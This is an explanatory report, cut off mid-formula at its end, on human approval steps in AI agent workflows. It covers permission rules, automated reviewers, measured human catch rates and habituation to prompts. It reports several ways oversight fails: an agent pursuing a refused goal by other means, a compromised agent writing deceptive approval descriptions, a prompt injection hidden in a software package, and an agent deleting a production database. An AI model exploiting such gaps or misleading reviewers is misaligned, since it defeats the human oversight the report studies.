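# What Human Approval Steps in AI Agent Workflows Accomplish

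## What an approval step is and what it could achieve

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions in other software, such as running commands, sending email or paying a bill. Many agent workflows include approval steps, where the agent asks a person for permission and cannot continue until they say yes or no. Companies and regulators often call this a "human in the loop", but the term doesn't specify what the human is there to do. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) pointed out in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers rarely specify it either, and that nobody can then judge whether the person has improved the system.

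An approval step could catch bad actions (verification), slow things down (friction), make someone answerable (accountability), or hold back actions that can't be undone (reversibility). Each of these jobs requires something different from the person and from the software.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to clean up the company's customer database, which years of imports have filled with duplicates and dead accounts. The agent reads the tables, classifies customers with no order since 2022 as clutter, and proposes a command that would delete 4,200 records. This is a tool call, a request for other software to perform one action with exact arguments (here, the table and the condition that selects the rows). The data hasn't changed yet, because the model has only produced the text of the request. Ordinary software around the model controls whether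 the request goes any further.

That layer begins with standing rules, which set in advance whether a kind of action is always allowed, always blocked or always referred to a person. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, checks "deny" rules, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and applies the first one that matches. According to Anthropic's documentation, a narrow permission therefore cannot override a broad prohibition. The full sequence in Anthropic's guide for developers has six steps: custom checks written by the organisation, deny rules, ask rules, the general mode of the session, allow rules, and a function that can put the question to a person. An ask rule sends the action straight to that last step. Otherwise, the person decides only what the earlier steps have left undecided, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) treats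 as a general pattern for agents.

The software enforces these rules whatever the model has read or been told, so an instruction hidden in a customer's record cannot override them. However, the rules for shell commands match the wording of a command, and Anthropic warns that they do not form a security boundary around a program. A rule that requires a person to approve deletions might miss the same deletion inside a script.

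If no rule blocks or allows the manager's deletion, the manager gets an approval prompt, a message that asks a person to allow or deny one action. For a shell command, Claude Code's prompt shows a short description, the command itself and a few possible answers. The person can choose "yes", "yes, and don't ask again for commands like this one", or "no". Sometimes they can also hand later decisions to an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in their place. A similar prompt for the deletion might show "Remove inactive customers" above a line of database code. It would not show that the condition matches 4,200 people, or that some of them have paid for support until 2028, unless someone had designed it to.

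Each answer has consequences beyond the one command. "Don't ask again" saves a standing rule, which for shell commands also covers future sessions in the same project, so one hurried click can approve later commands that nobody reviews. If the user answers "no" with a comment, the agent receives the comment as a reason and keeps working, and it may try another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners. One had refused several requests from a coding agent, then watched it continue by other means and could not tell whether it still respected the limits.

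After the user approves a call, it runs, though it may pass through other software before it reaches the database. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracing an action from approval, through any later changes, to its lasting effect, and its author's own approval queue failed that audit. Finally, the software records the decision. Anthropic's log entry includes the time, the tool, "accept" or "reject", and whether the answer came from a setting, a custom check or the user, but it cannot show whether the user read the command.

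### Where approval can sit

The manager could have been asked about the same deletion earlier or later. With plan approval, a person makes a single decision about the agent's plan before it starts. The agent might propose to merge duplicates, delete customers inactive since 2022 and standardise the addresses. A manager reading that in plain English has a fair chance of noticing that "inactive" includes people on long contracts. But the plan doesn't show the exact command, which may not do what the plan described. In Anthropic's plan mode, the person who approves a plan also chooses whether to review each edit afterwards or leave that to the automated reviewer.

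People seem to respond differently to plans than to requests for individual permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission requests. Rejecting a plan is also how a user asks for a better one, so many of those rejections may have nothing to do with danger. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that users are thirteen times as vigilant about plans.

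An approval step can also control whether an agent gets broader permissions. For example, an agent working on a test copy of a database may ask for write access to the live one, and a single approval then covers every later command within that access. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that most deployed systems allow such permissions to grow during a session but not shrink. They trace the coding agent Replit's deletion of a production database in July 2025 to a configuration that gave it write access to live resources during development work.

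The last place for an approval step is after the work is finished. The agent tidies a copy of the database, and the manager compares it with the original before replacing anything. Programmers have long worked this way. A developer proposes a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before merging it into the shared code. The reviewer sees the actual result rather than a plan or a command, but may have far more to read. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement as letting the agent act and then inspecting the results "before committing or continuing". It requires that the work has not yet taken effect, so it cannot be used for a deletion made directly on the live database.

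Workflows often combine these positions. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that requires humans to review the specification, the design, the product before release, and the final merge. Because reviewers have different information and workloads at each position, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure what reviewers detect and how well they intervene, not just whether there is an approval button.

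Approval while the agent is running is common. Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found it in 15 of them (71%). Sixteen systems limited what the agent could reach, and 14 had written rules. Most of the approval prompts concerned single commands, and these prompts contained the least information for the user. Rarer kinds of approval came with more detail, such as a line-by-line comparison of a changed file. The survey relied on public documentation and predates August 2026, when Anthropic began making its automated reviewer the default, so a person now answers a smaller share of requests than those counts suggest.

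### The four jobs and their tests

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for putting a person in an automated process. Verification, friction and accountability correspond closely to three of them. Reversibility has no exact counterpart, but it is related to resilience, their term for having a person as a backstop when automation breaks down. They also list a "stand-in" role, in which the person's presence shows that somebody has done something about the risk. An approval step can fill that role even if it fails all four of the tests below.

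Verification means catching bad actions, and it works if the reviewer refuses harmful actions more often than harmless ones. Checking this requires four rates. In the following invented example, agents make 1,000 requests, 20 of which would do harm.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Approved | 10 | 960 | 970 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of requests that are harmful before review (here 20 in 1,000, or 2%). The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer blocks (10 of 20, or 50%). The false rejection rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer blocks (20 of 980, or about 2%). The approval rate is the share of all requests that the reviewer approves (970 of 1,000, or 97%).

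This reviewer passes the test, since the 50% catch rate is well above the 2% false rejection rate. A reviewer who refused 30 requests at random would have the same 97% approval rate but would catch, on average, fewer than one of the harmful requests. The catch rate and the false rejection rate would both be 3%, so the random reviewer would verify nothing.

The arithmetic behind this is short. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate, then

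approval rate = 1 − [*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*].

When *b* is 2%, a reviewer who catches every harmful request has an approval rate only two percentage points lower than one who catches none. Anthropic's figure of 97% approval among Claude Code users could therefore come from careful or careless reviewers. Telling them apart requires testing them on requests already known to be harmful or harmless.

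The base rate also affects how refusals feel to reviewers, because it changes how often a refusal stops something harmful. In the table, one refusal in three does. If only 2 requests in 1,000 were harmful and the reviewer's catch and false rejection rates stayed the same, about one in 21 would. A stricter reviewer would typically catch more harmful requests but also reject more harmless ones. Crootof and colleagues note the same tradeoff in medical classifiers, where catching more dangerous skin lesions typically means flagging more benign ones.

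Friction can also help, even when the person knows nothing about the action. Many automated harms come from speed, and Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could tame high-frequency trading by requiring human approval of each trade. Friction works if the pause itself changes behaviour, for example if the sales manager has to wait ten minutes before confirming the deletion and remembers the long contracts in that time. If the manager still approves the deletion after the wait, the pause has only delayed it. An experimenter could distinguish friction from verification by keeping the wording of the prompt fixed and varying the wait. The pause can also change behaviour for the worse, as when an impatient user switches the prompts off.

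An approval step provides accountability if a person with knowledge and the power to refuse can be held to the decision. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold someone responsible who has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. The manager in the example knows the customers and so probably has the judgement, but is less likely to have the information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a prompt reading "allow this action?" hides what authority the person is granting, and an agent working under the manager's login may use rights that the manager has forgotten having. The manager's power is also doubtful if the agent can reach the same result another way after a refusal. Holding anyone to a decision also requires a record of who made it. The four-review workflow in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM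 Coding Agents* logs each rejection with a time and a reviewer's identifier, whereas a bare "accept" from a shared account would not show who approved the action.

To keep an agent's work reversible, irreversible actions must wait for approval, while other actions can proceed in a form that somebody can undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends human decisions at set points, matched to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, because people cannot approve every step of a long chain of actions. The type of action is a poor guide to whether it should wait. Salerno and colleagues found in a survey that 69.2% of practitioners were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests. Yet practitioners they had interviewed earlier also relied on backups to make mistakes recoverable, and deleting a file that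 has a good backup does little harm. The researchers suggest that prompts should show whether and how an action can be rolled back.

The company could have the database's delete command move records into a holding table for 30 days. The agent could then tidy the database without asking, and approval would be needed only when someone empties the holding table. An email telling 4,200 customers that their accounts have closed would still have to wait for approval, because it can't be recalled. The holding table works even if the manager never reads a prompt, but an irreversible action like the email will go ahead if the manager approves it without reading the request.

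## How often people catch harmful agent actions

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people refuse harmful requests. The same article announced auto mode, the company's automated reviewer, as the new default in Claude Code.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command could not run, because only the text had changed.

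The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, the margin of error for the human catch rate is about two percentage points.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation, a weakening response to something seen repeatedly, would produce this pattern. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

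Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether the 13.6% catch rate comes from a few careful people who read every prompt or from a large majority who read one now and then.

### What a person adds to the automated reviewer

A company could use both reviewers so that each might catch what the other misses. Anthropic reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the automated reviewer allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction.

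| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the automated reviewer could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The automated reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so the person adds 0.6 percentage points and has to answer every prompt in the session to do so.

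If people and the automated reviewer made their mistakes independently, the testers' 13.6% catch rate means they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, but they caught 6. A shortfall that large would happen by chance less than once in a hundred experiments, so it's more likely that some commands were hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few commands, the 116 misses might involve only a handful that happened to look innocuous.

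The 89% figure assumes that the automated reviewer's refusal is final. If the person can overrule it, the pair does much worse. If the reviewer referred each command it would have blocked to the person, and the person decided as the testers did, the pair would stop only the 137 commands that both blocked, or 13.0%, slightly fewer than the person alone. People would probably look harder at a request that came with an objection, so 13% is a pessimistic estimate. But something like this can happen in Claude Code. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for approval, and after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. For a few categories, such as sending secrets outside the company, Anthropic designed the automated reviewer never to approve the action, and a user who wants it anyway must leave auto mode or run the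 command personally.

### Limits of the experiment, and a critic

Anthropic sells the product it tested and has commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. According to the same article, business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

Anthropic also gives no false rejection rate from the experiment for the testers or the automated reviewer. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test of auto mode, quotes earlier Anthropic figures of 0.4% false rejections and 17% misses on real traffic, and found more misses on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The miss rate depends on the test. The automated reviewer let through 11% of the commands in the tester experiment and, after improvements, 7% of the synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research built to defeat it.

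The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely practitioners watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or rushed they are. A developer with a live database might read more carefully than someone in a borrowed test environment. But they may also have a deadline and a long history of uneventful approvals, so the real catch rate isn't necessarily higher.

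Anthropic also studied real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and that came from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

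These sessions had the real stakes that the experiment lacked, but users chose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest jobs. Anthropic recommends that users personally review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose ten sessions in each mode did serious harm. If the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same.

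The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed on *Simon Willison's Weblog* that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material that the agent will read. His example was a third-party software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before running the tests. That command would look like ordinary setup and would presumably be as hard for a person to spot as for a model. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

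The caption on Anthropic's chart, which Willison also reproduced, calls the participants "paid developers", while the article calls them "paid professional testers". The difference matters because a participant who can't read shell commands can't be expected to refuse a dangerous one.

The claims about prompt injection rest on an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from another company, Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But attacks on these models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without any reviewer, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. The evaluation also included no human reviewers. Of Anthropic's published numerical results, only the tester experiment and the flagged sessions compare auto mode with people.

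### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users as a sign that many approve by reflex. The rate was 93% in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove rubber-stamping, which means approving a request without examining it in a way that could have led to refusal. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. Claude Code's users refuse 30 in every 1,000, so at that rate at least 29 of those refusals must have some other cause. The user may dislike the agent's approach or have changed their mind about the task.

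The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have become better at proposing what they want. The group of people answering prompts may also have changed as others moved to auto mode.

The tester experiment is more informative because the experimenters knew which command was dangerous. Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all requests. Anthropic hasn't said how often the testers refused harmless commands, but if they did so at a similar 3%, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one, so they were checking the commands a little. After 50 prompts, a catch rate of 5% would barely differ from that 3%. The comparison is rough because it involves two different groups of people.

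Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single commands. They must be reading at least some of the plans, and a general reluctance to say no doesn't explain the low refusal rate for commands. But the difference doesn't prove that users review commands less carefully, because perfectly attentive users would have the same refusal rates if 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed changing.

### Three permission designs for everyday users

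Most people who will supervise agents don't write software. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through one simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's goals and 7 went beyond the task. For example, it tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, read private messages, permanently delete an old work timesheet and post publicly that the user was travelling. Prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient.

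Yan compared three designs. In the per-action design, 34 people approved or denied every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and only 5.9% of the required ones, so they could tell the two apart reasonably well. Each decision took about eight seconds.

Another 44 people worked with an automated reviewer, which let 8 actions run and referred the other 10 to the person. Those 10 included all 7 actions that went beyond the task. The reviewer could not block actions itself, so the result depended on the person's judgement. When asked, people approved 46.1% of the 7 actions and blocked 53.9%.

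Before the day began, the remaining 35 people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, the lowest rate of the three groups. After adjustment, their rate was 20 percentage points lower than the per-action group's (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). The gap between the rules group and the automated reviewer group was smaller and was not statistically significant after Yan's correction for multiple comparisons.

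Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", so most left the decision to the participant each time. Across the 35 participants, the agent attempted 245 actions beyond the task. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 and denied 66. Participants therefore explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

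People in the rules group approved two-thirds of these requests, compared with 40% of the same kinds of request in the per-action group. Selection may account for part of the difference, because participants who objected most strongly to a kind of action could choose "never" and not see prompts about it. But selection can't explain the rules group's lower overall blocking rate, which includes the "never" blocks. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but this is a guess, because Yan did not collect participants' reasons.

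For the two actions that read private information, a "never" rule would have been safer than "ask" and would not have blocked anything useful, because both actions went beyond the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask", which looks like the cautious option. In 56 cases, participants received a request under an "ask" rule for an action they had said before the simulation that the agent should never take. They approved 24 of these requests. Participants in all three designs reported feeling highly in control.

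An action can go beyond the task without doing harm. In the per-action group, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding the call raises that group's blocking rate to about 68%. No real money or data was at risk. Yan also added 19 of the people in the rules group later, without random assignment. Among the 94 participants in the original randomised sample, the gap between the rules and per-action groups was slightly larger, at 25 points.

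### When the agent deceives the user

"Buy a $25 lounge pass" accurately describes the action, but if an attacker has compromised the agent, its output may mislead the person reading it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had compromised. Each person completed three realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or comparing travel options, and the agent was deceptive in all three. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

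The 8.6% detection rate in the abstract covers only the 183 people whose sole protection was a one-time disclaimer at the start. The rate was 20.0% among people who saw a constant reminder beside the agent's responses, 25.0% among those who got an alert that interrupted their work when the output was suspicious, and 14.1% overall. The comparison between warnings is a little uncertain because Li and colleagues report three groups of about 100 people in their methods but groups of 183, 60 and 60 in their results.

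None of these percentages is a catch rate, because someone who noticed a problem may have accepted the agent's work anyway, and a direct question afterwards may have prompted doubts the person hadn't had at the time. Only 2.7% correctly identified the deception. Before the tasks, about three-quarters of participants felt sure they could spot problems with AI, but those with high confidence noticed no more than those with low confidence (8.0% against 8.9%).

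A compromised agent may itself write the description in the approval prompt. A user who judges the action by that description is trusting the system that the prompt is meant to check.

### Why the rates differ so much

The percentages above range from 5% late in a tester's session to 60% in Yan's per-action group. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports catch rates from 45% with a plain prompt to 76% with the best of four interfaces. The experiments differed in several ways.

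| Experiment | Harmful or unwanted share | Participants' main task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | Coding | 13.6% blocked |
| Yan, per-action approval | 7 of 18 requests | Supervising the agent | 59.6% blocked |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 requests | Reviewing requests | 45% to 76% blocked |
| Li and colleagues | Every task | Completing the task | 14.1% noticed |

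Reviewers have more reason to read requests carefully when harmful ones are common. If half are harmful, a reviewer soon finds one, but if only one in 50 is, nearly every careful reading turns up nothing. Harmful requests are probably rarer still in ordinary use, so the higher detection rates measured in laboratories likely overstate how often people catch them in practice. But rarity can't fully explain why people miss them, because every task in the study by Li and colleagues involved a deception and most people still noticed nothing.

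The researchers had encouraged those participants to concentrate on their task, and one said afterwards that they had been "more focused on solving problems" than on risk alerts. Anthropic's testers also had code to work on, whereas deciding was the only task in the other two experiments. At work, an approval prompt usually interrupts someone who is trying to finish a job, so everyday use is closer to the two experiments with low rates.

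Anthropic's testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later. Fatigue from earlier prompts can explain that drop, but not the low starting rate. Even early in a session, the testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than Yan's participants caught unwanted actions.

The harm may also have been easier to see in some experiments than in others. A $25 purchase is easy to understand, while judging a shell command may require technical knowledge and some idea of what the files contain. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code, and varied whether the supplied checks exposed the fault. Participants readily identified the fault when the checks failed, but when the faulty code passed, they found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault survived,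 they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

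## Why people stop reading repeated prompts

Habituation may explain why Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. Security researchers studied it in browser warnings, installation dialogs and app permissions for years before coding agents existed. Their experiments help distinguish it from other reasons people click "yes" without reading.

### How habituation develops

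Suppose a coding agent asks a developer for permission to run a test script. The developer reads the command and approves it, and nothing goes wrong. The agent soon asks again, with the same result. By the twentieth prompt, the developer recognises the box by its shape and clicks to approve before reading the text. If the next command deletes files, the developer approves that too, because it appears in the same box.

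Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, use a theory from neuroscience to explain why people tune out repeated warnings. When people first see something, the brain forms a mental model of it. If what they see later matches the model, the brain suppresses its response and relies on the model instead. This happens automatically and without awareness, so a person can't simply decide to keep paying attention. In an earlier brain-scanning study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues, visual processing showed a "dramatic drop" after only the second exposure to a warning, according to an abstract in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*.

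People also answer repeated prompts faster. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, showed different groups 1, 3 or 20 harmless dialogs and timed the response to the last one. The median response took 9.3 seconds for a first dialog, 3.0 for a third and 2.0 for a twentieth. Some of that speedup is ordinary practice, since people don't need to reread familiar instructions.

People can carry the learned response over to new prompts that only look like familiar ones. Böhme and Köpsell (2010, *Trained to accept?*) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People agreed more often when the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, which most computer users have clicked through many times. They agreed less often when the wording was polite or the buttons stressed that the choice was voluntary. Böhme and Köpsell inferred habituation from this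 pattern rather than measuring it. In a browser-warning experiment by Sunshine and colleagues (2009), reviewed by Vance and colleagues, participants remembered their answers to earlier warnings and repeated them for new ones, even when the risk was different.

Consequences also affect how carefully people answer. In their main experiment, Busse and colleagues asked 1,236 online workers to decide whether to open messages and told them to accept only those signed by the University of Bonn. Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted a message from an unknown signer. Their error rate was 12 to 14 percentage points lower than that of people with no money at stake. The best-fitting statistical model included no interaction between the money and the number of earlier dialogs, so the stakes seem to have made people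 more careful in general rather than slowing habituation.

### Five days in a scanner and three weeks on a phone

Most early experiments lasted a single session, so Vance and colleagues studied what happens over several days and whether a break helps. They put 15 people in a brain scanner for half an hour on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes. Every day the participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed colour, gained a symbol or moved.

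Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 places per picture on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline, and the brain scans showed no significant recovery on the last day. Attention to the changing warnings declined more slowly. To allow for tiredness, the researchers included new pictures each day and compared the brain's responses to new and repeated pictures.

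Because the scanner experiment measured attention rather than safe behaviour, the team ran a second experiment on people's own phones. Students installed and ranked three apps every weekday for three weeks, using an app store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told participants to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and participants had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started.

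The 102 students in the analysis saw about five permission warnings a day, and more than a third of those included a forbidden permission. At the start, students rejected 87% of risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. The odds of rejecting a risky app were about twice as high after a day or more without warnings, though that estimate is imprecise.

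The quiz makes it unlikely that students misunderstood the rules, and boredom with the study can't easily explain the gap between the groups, because both took part for the same three weeks. But the supposedly risky apps were secretly safe, so some students may have installed one, seen no harm, and reasonably concluded that the warnings didn't matter.

### Other reasons for approving without reading

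Habituation makes people less attentive to familiar prompts, while tiredness makes them less attentive to everything, including prompts they have never seen. An experimenter could tell the two apart by showing an unfamiliar prompt at the end of a long session. If people read it carefully after clicking through the usual ones, tiredness isn't the main problem.

Other people read the prompt but don't understand it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to permissions while installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant, so paying more attention would have done little for most of them.

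The same two problems occur with agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported incidents it analyses. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script. Changing the prompt's colour might get someone to read it, but they still wouldn't know what the script does.

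People may also decide that reading isn't worth the effort. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that ignoring security advice is often rational, because following it takes everyone a little time every day, while the attack it prevents would harm only a few people. One of his examples was certificate warnings, which browsers show when they can't verify a website's identity. Nearly all of these warnings were false alarms.

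Many users of coding agents seem to have made a similar calculation. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Habituation alone would not change these settings, so these users must have chosen to see fewer prompts, though exhaustion may have influenced the choice. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, since they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

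These causes need different remedies. A habituated developer would want to stop the dangerous command but doesn't notice it, so redesigning the prompt may help. A developer who has decided the prompts are worthless will probably ignore them whatever they look like, until a larger share of them matter.

### Browser warnings in the field

Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) used more than 25 million warnings shown to real Firefox and Chrome users to test whether people heed security warnings. Laboratory results had led many experts to believe that nobody does. The table gives the approximate share of warnings that people clicked through.

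| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware or phishing site | 10% | 25% |
| Website identity not verified | 33% | 70% |

Most people turned back at three of the four kinds of warning. The differences between browsers suggest that design matters, although Firefox and Chrome also have different users. Google later redesigned Chrome's identity warning to steer people towards the safe option, and the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

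Users were least likely to heed the most common identity error, which Akhawe and Felt took as a sign that people had grown tired of it. However, a very common error may also be less harmful. Clicking through isn't necessarily a mistake, since the person may know, for example, that their employer's website has an expired certificate.

### Making people look at the part that matters

A prompt can require the user to do something with its most important text. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested this on 872 people, who had five minutes to answer as many identical dialogs as they could. At first "yes" was the only possible answer, and one field showed a count of the dialogs. After two and a half minutes in most versions, the field changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early.

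With a plain dialog, 14% of people followed the instruction the first time it appeared, and about 60% never did. Highlighting the field in yellow and black made almost no difference (15%). When people had to move the mouse across the text before they could press "yes", 58% noticed the change at once, and when they had to retype the text, 73% did. The task strongly encouraged speed, so the 14% probably understates how often people notice changes in ordinary dialogs, although a developer with a deadline is under some of the same pressure.

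That experiment couldn't measure how much attention people had lost, because everyone had already seen many dialogs. A year later, *Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, varied the number of repetitions. With a plain dialog, the share of people who noticed the change fell to about a third of its starting level. Making people swipe across or retype the text appeared to prevent the decline. Busse and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2019 and got a less encouraging result for swiping. The percentages below, calculated from the counts in their paper, are the shares of people who responded to the change the first time.

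| Dialogs before the change | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

Swiping beat the plain dialog in every row, but in 2019 it lost about a third of its effect after 20 dialogs. In the main experiment with the message signatures, though, 20 earlier dialogs had almost no effect on people who had to swipe. Swiping clearly helps people notice the text, but how well it resists habituation is less certain.

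In all of these experiments, the designers knew which field would contain the critical information. An agent's command may be dangerous because of one character in a file path, or because of a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show. Making a developer retype the whole command would be slow and wouldn't reveal what is in the script.

### Sign-in requests and number matching

Companies often protect accounts by sending an approval request to the employee's phone when someone enters the correct password. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger one request after another. Eventually the employee may approve one out of habit, by mistake, or to stop the notifications.

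Number matching makes this harder. The login screen displays a number, and the employee must type it into the phone to approve the request. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, so a reflexive tap no longer lets the attacker in. The attacker would have to pass the number on, for instance by phoning and pretending to be technical support. Because the victim lacks the number, this protection doesn't depend on noticing anything, whereas retyping text in the dialog experiments helped people notice a change.

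Approval prompts for agents have no close equivalent. The developer started the session and would see any number the software displayed. Typing it would prove that a person was present and made some effort, but not that they had judged the command.

### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

Even an alert reviewer may miss a harmful request when almost every request is harmless. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

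Later experiments supported different explanations. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect nearly vanished when searchers could correct their last answer, so many misses may have been hasty key presses. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) allowed corrections in harder searches, but people still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Both explanations could apply to an approval prompt. A developer may press "yes" a moment before recognising the danger, or stop looking too early because there is usually nothing to find.

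Habituation experiments can also confound repetition with rarity. In the main experiment by Busse and colleagues, about half the dialogs were dangerous for people who first saw one harmless dialog, compared with about one in 20 for people who first saw 20. With the plain dialog, the second group's error rate was 16 percentage points higher, but the design doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of rarity.

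Some of the effect is rational. Suppose a reviewer notices something odd about a command, and this oddity is *L* times as common among harmful commands as among harmless ones. Let *b* be the base rate, *H* the cost of approving a harmful command and *R* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing has the lower expected cost if

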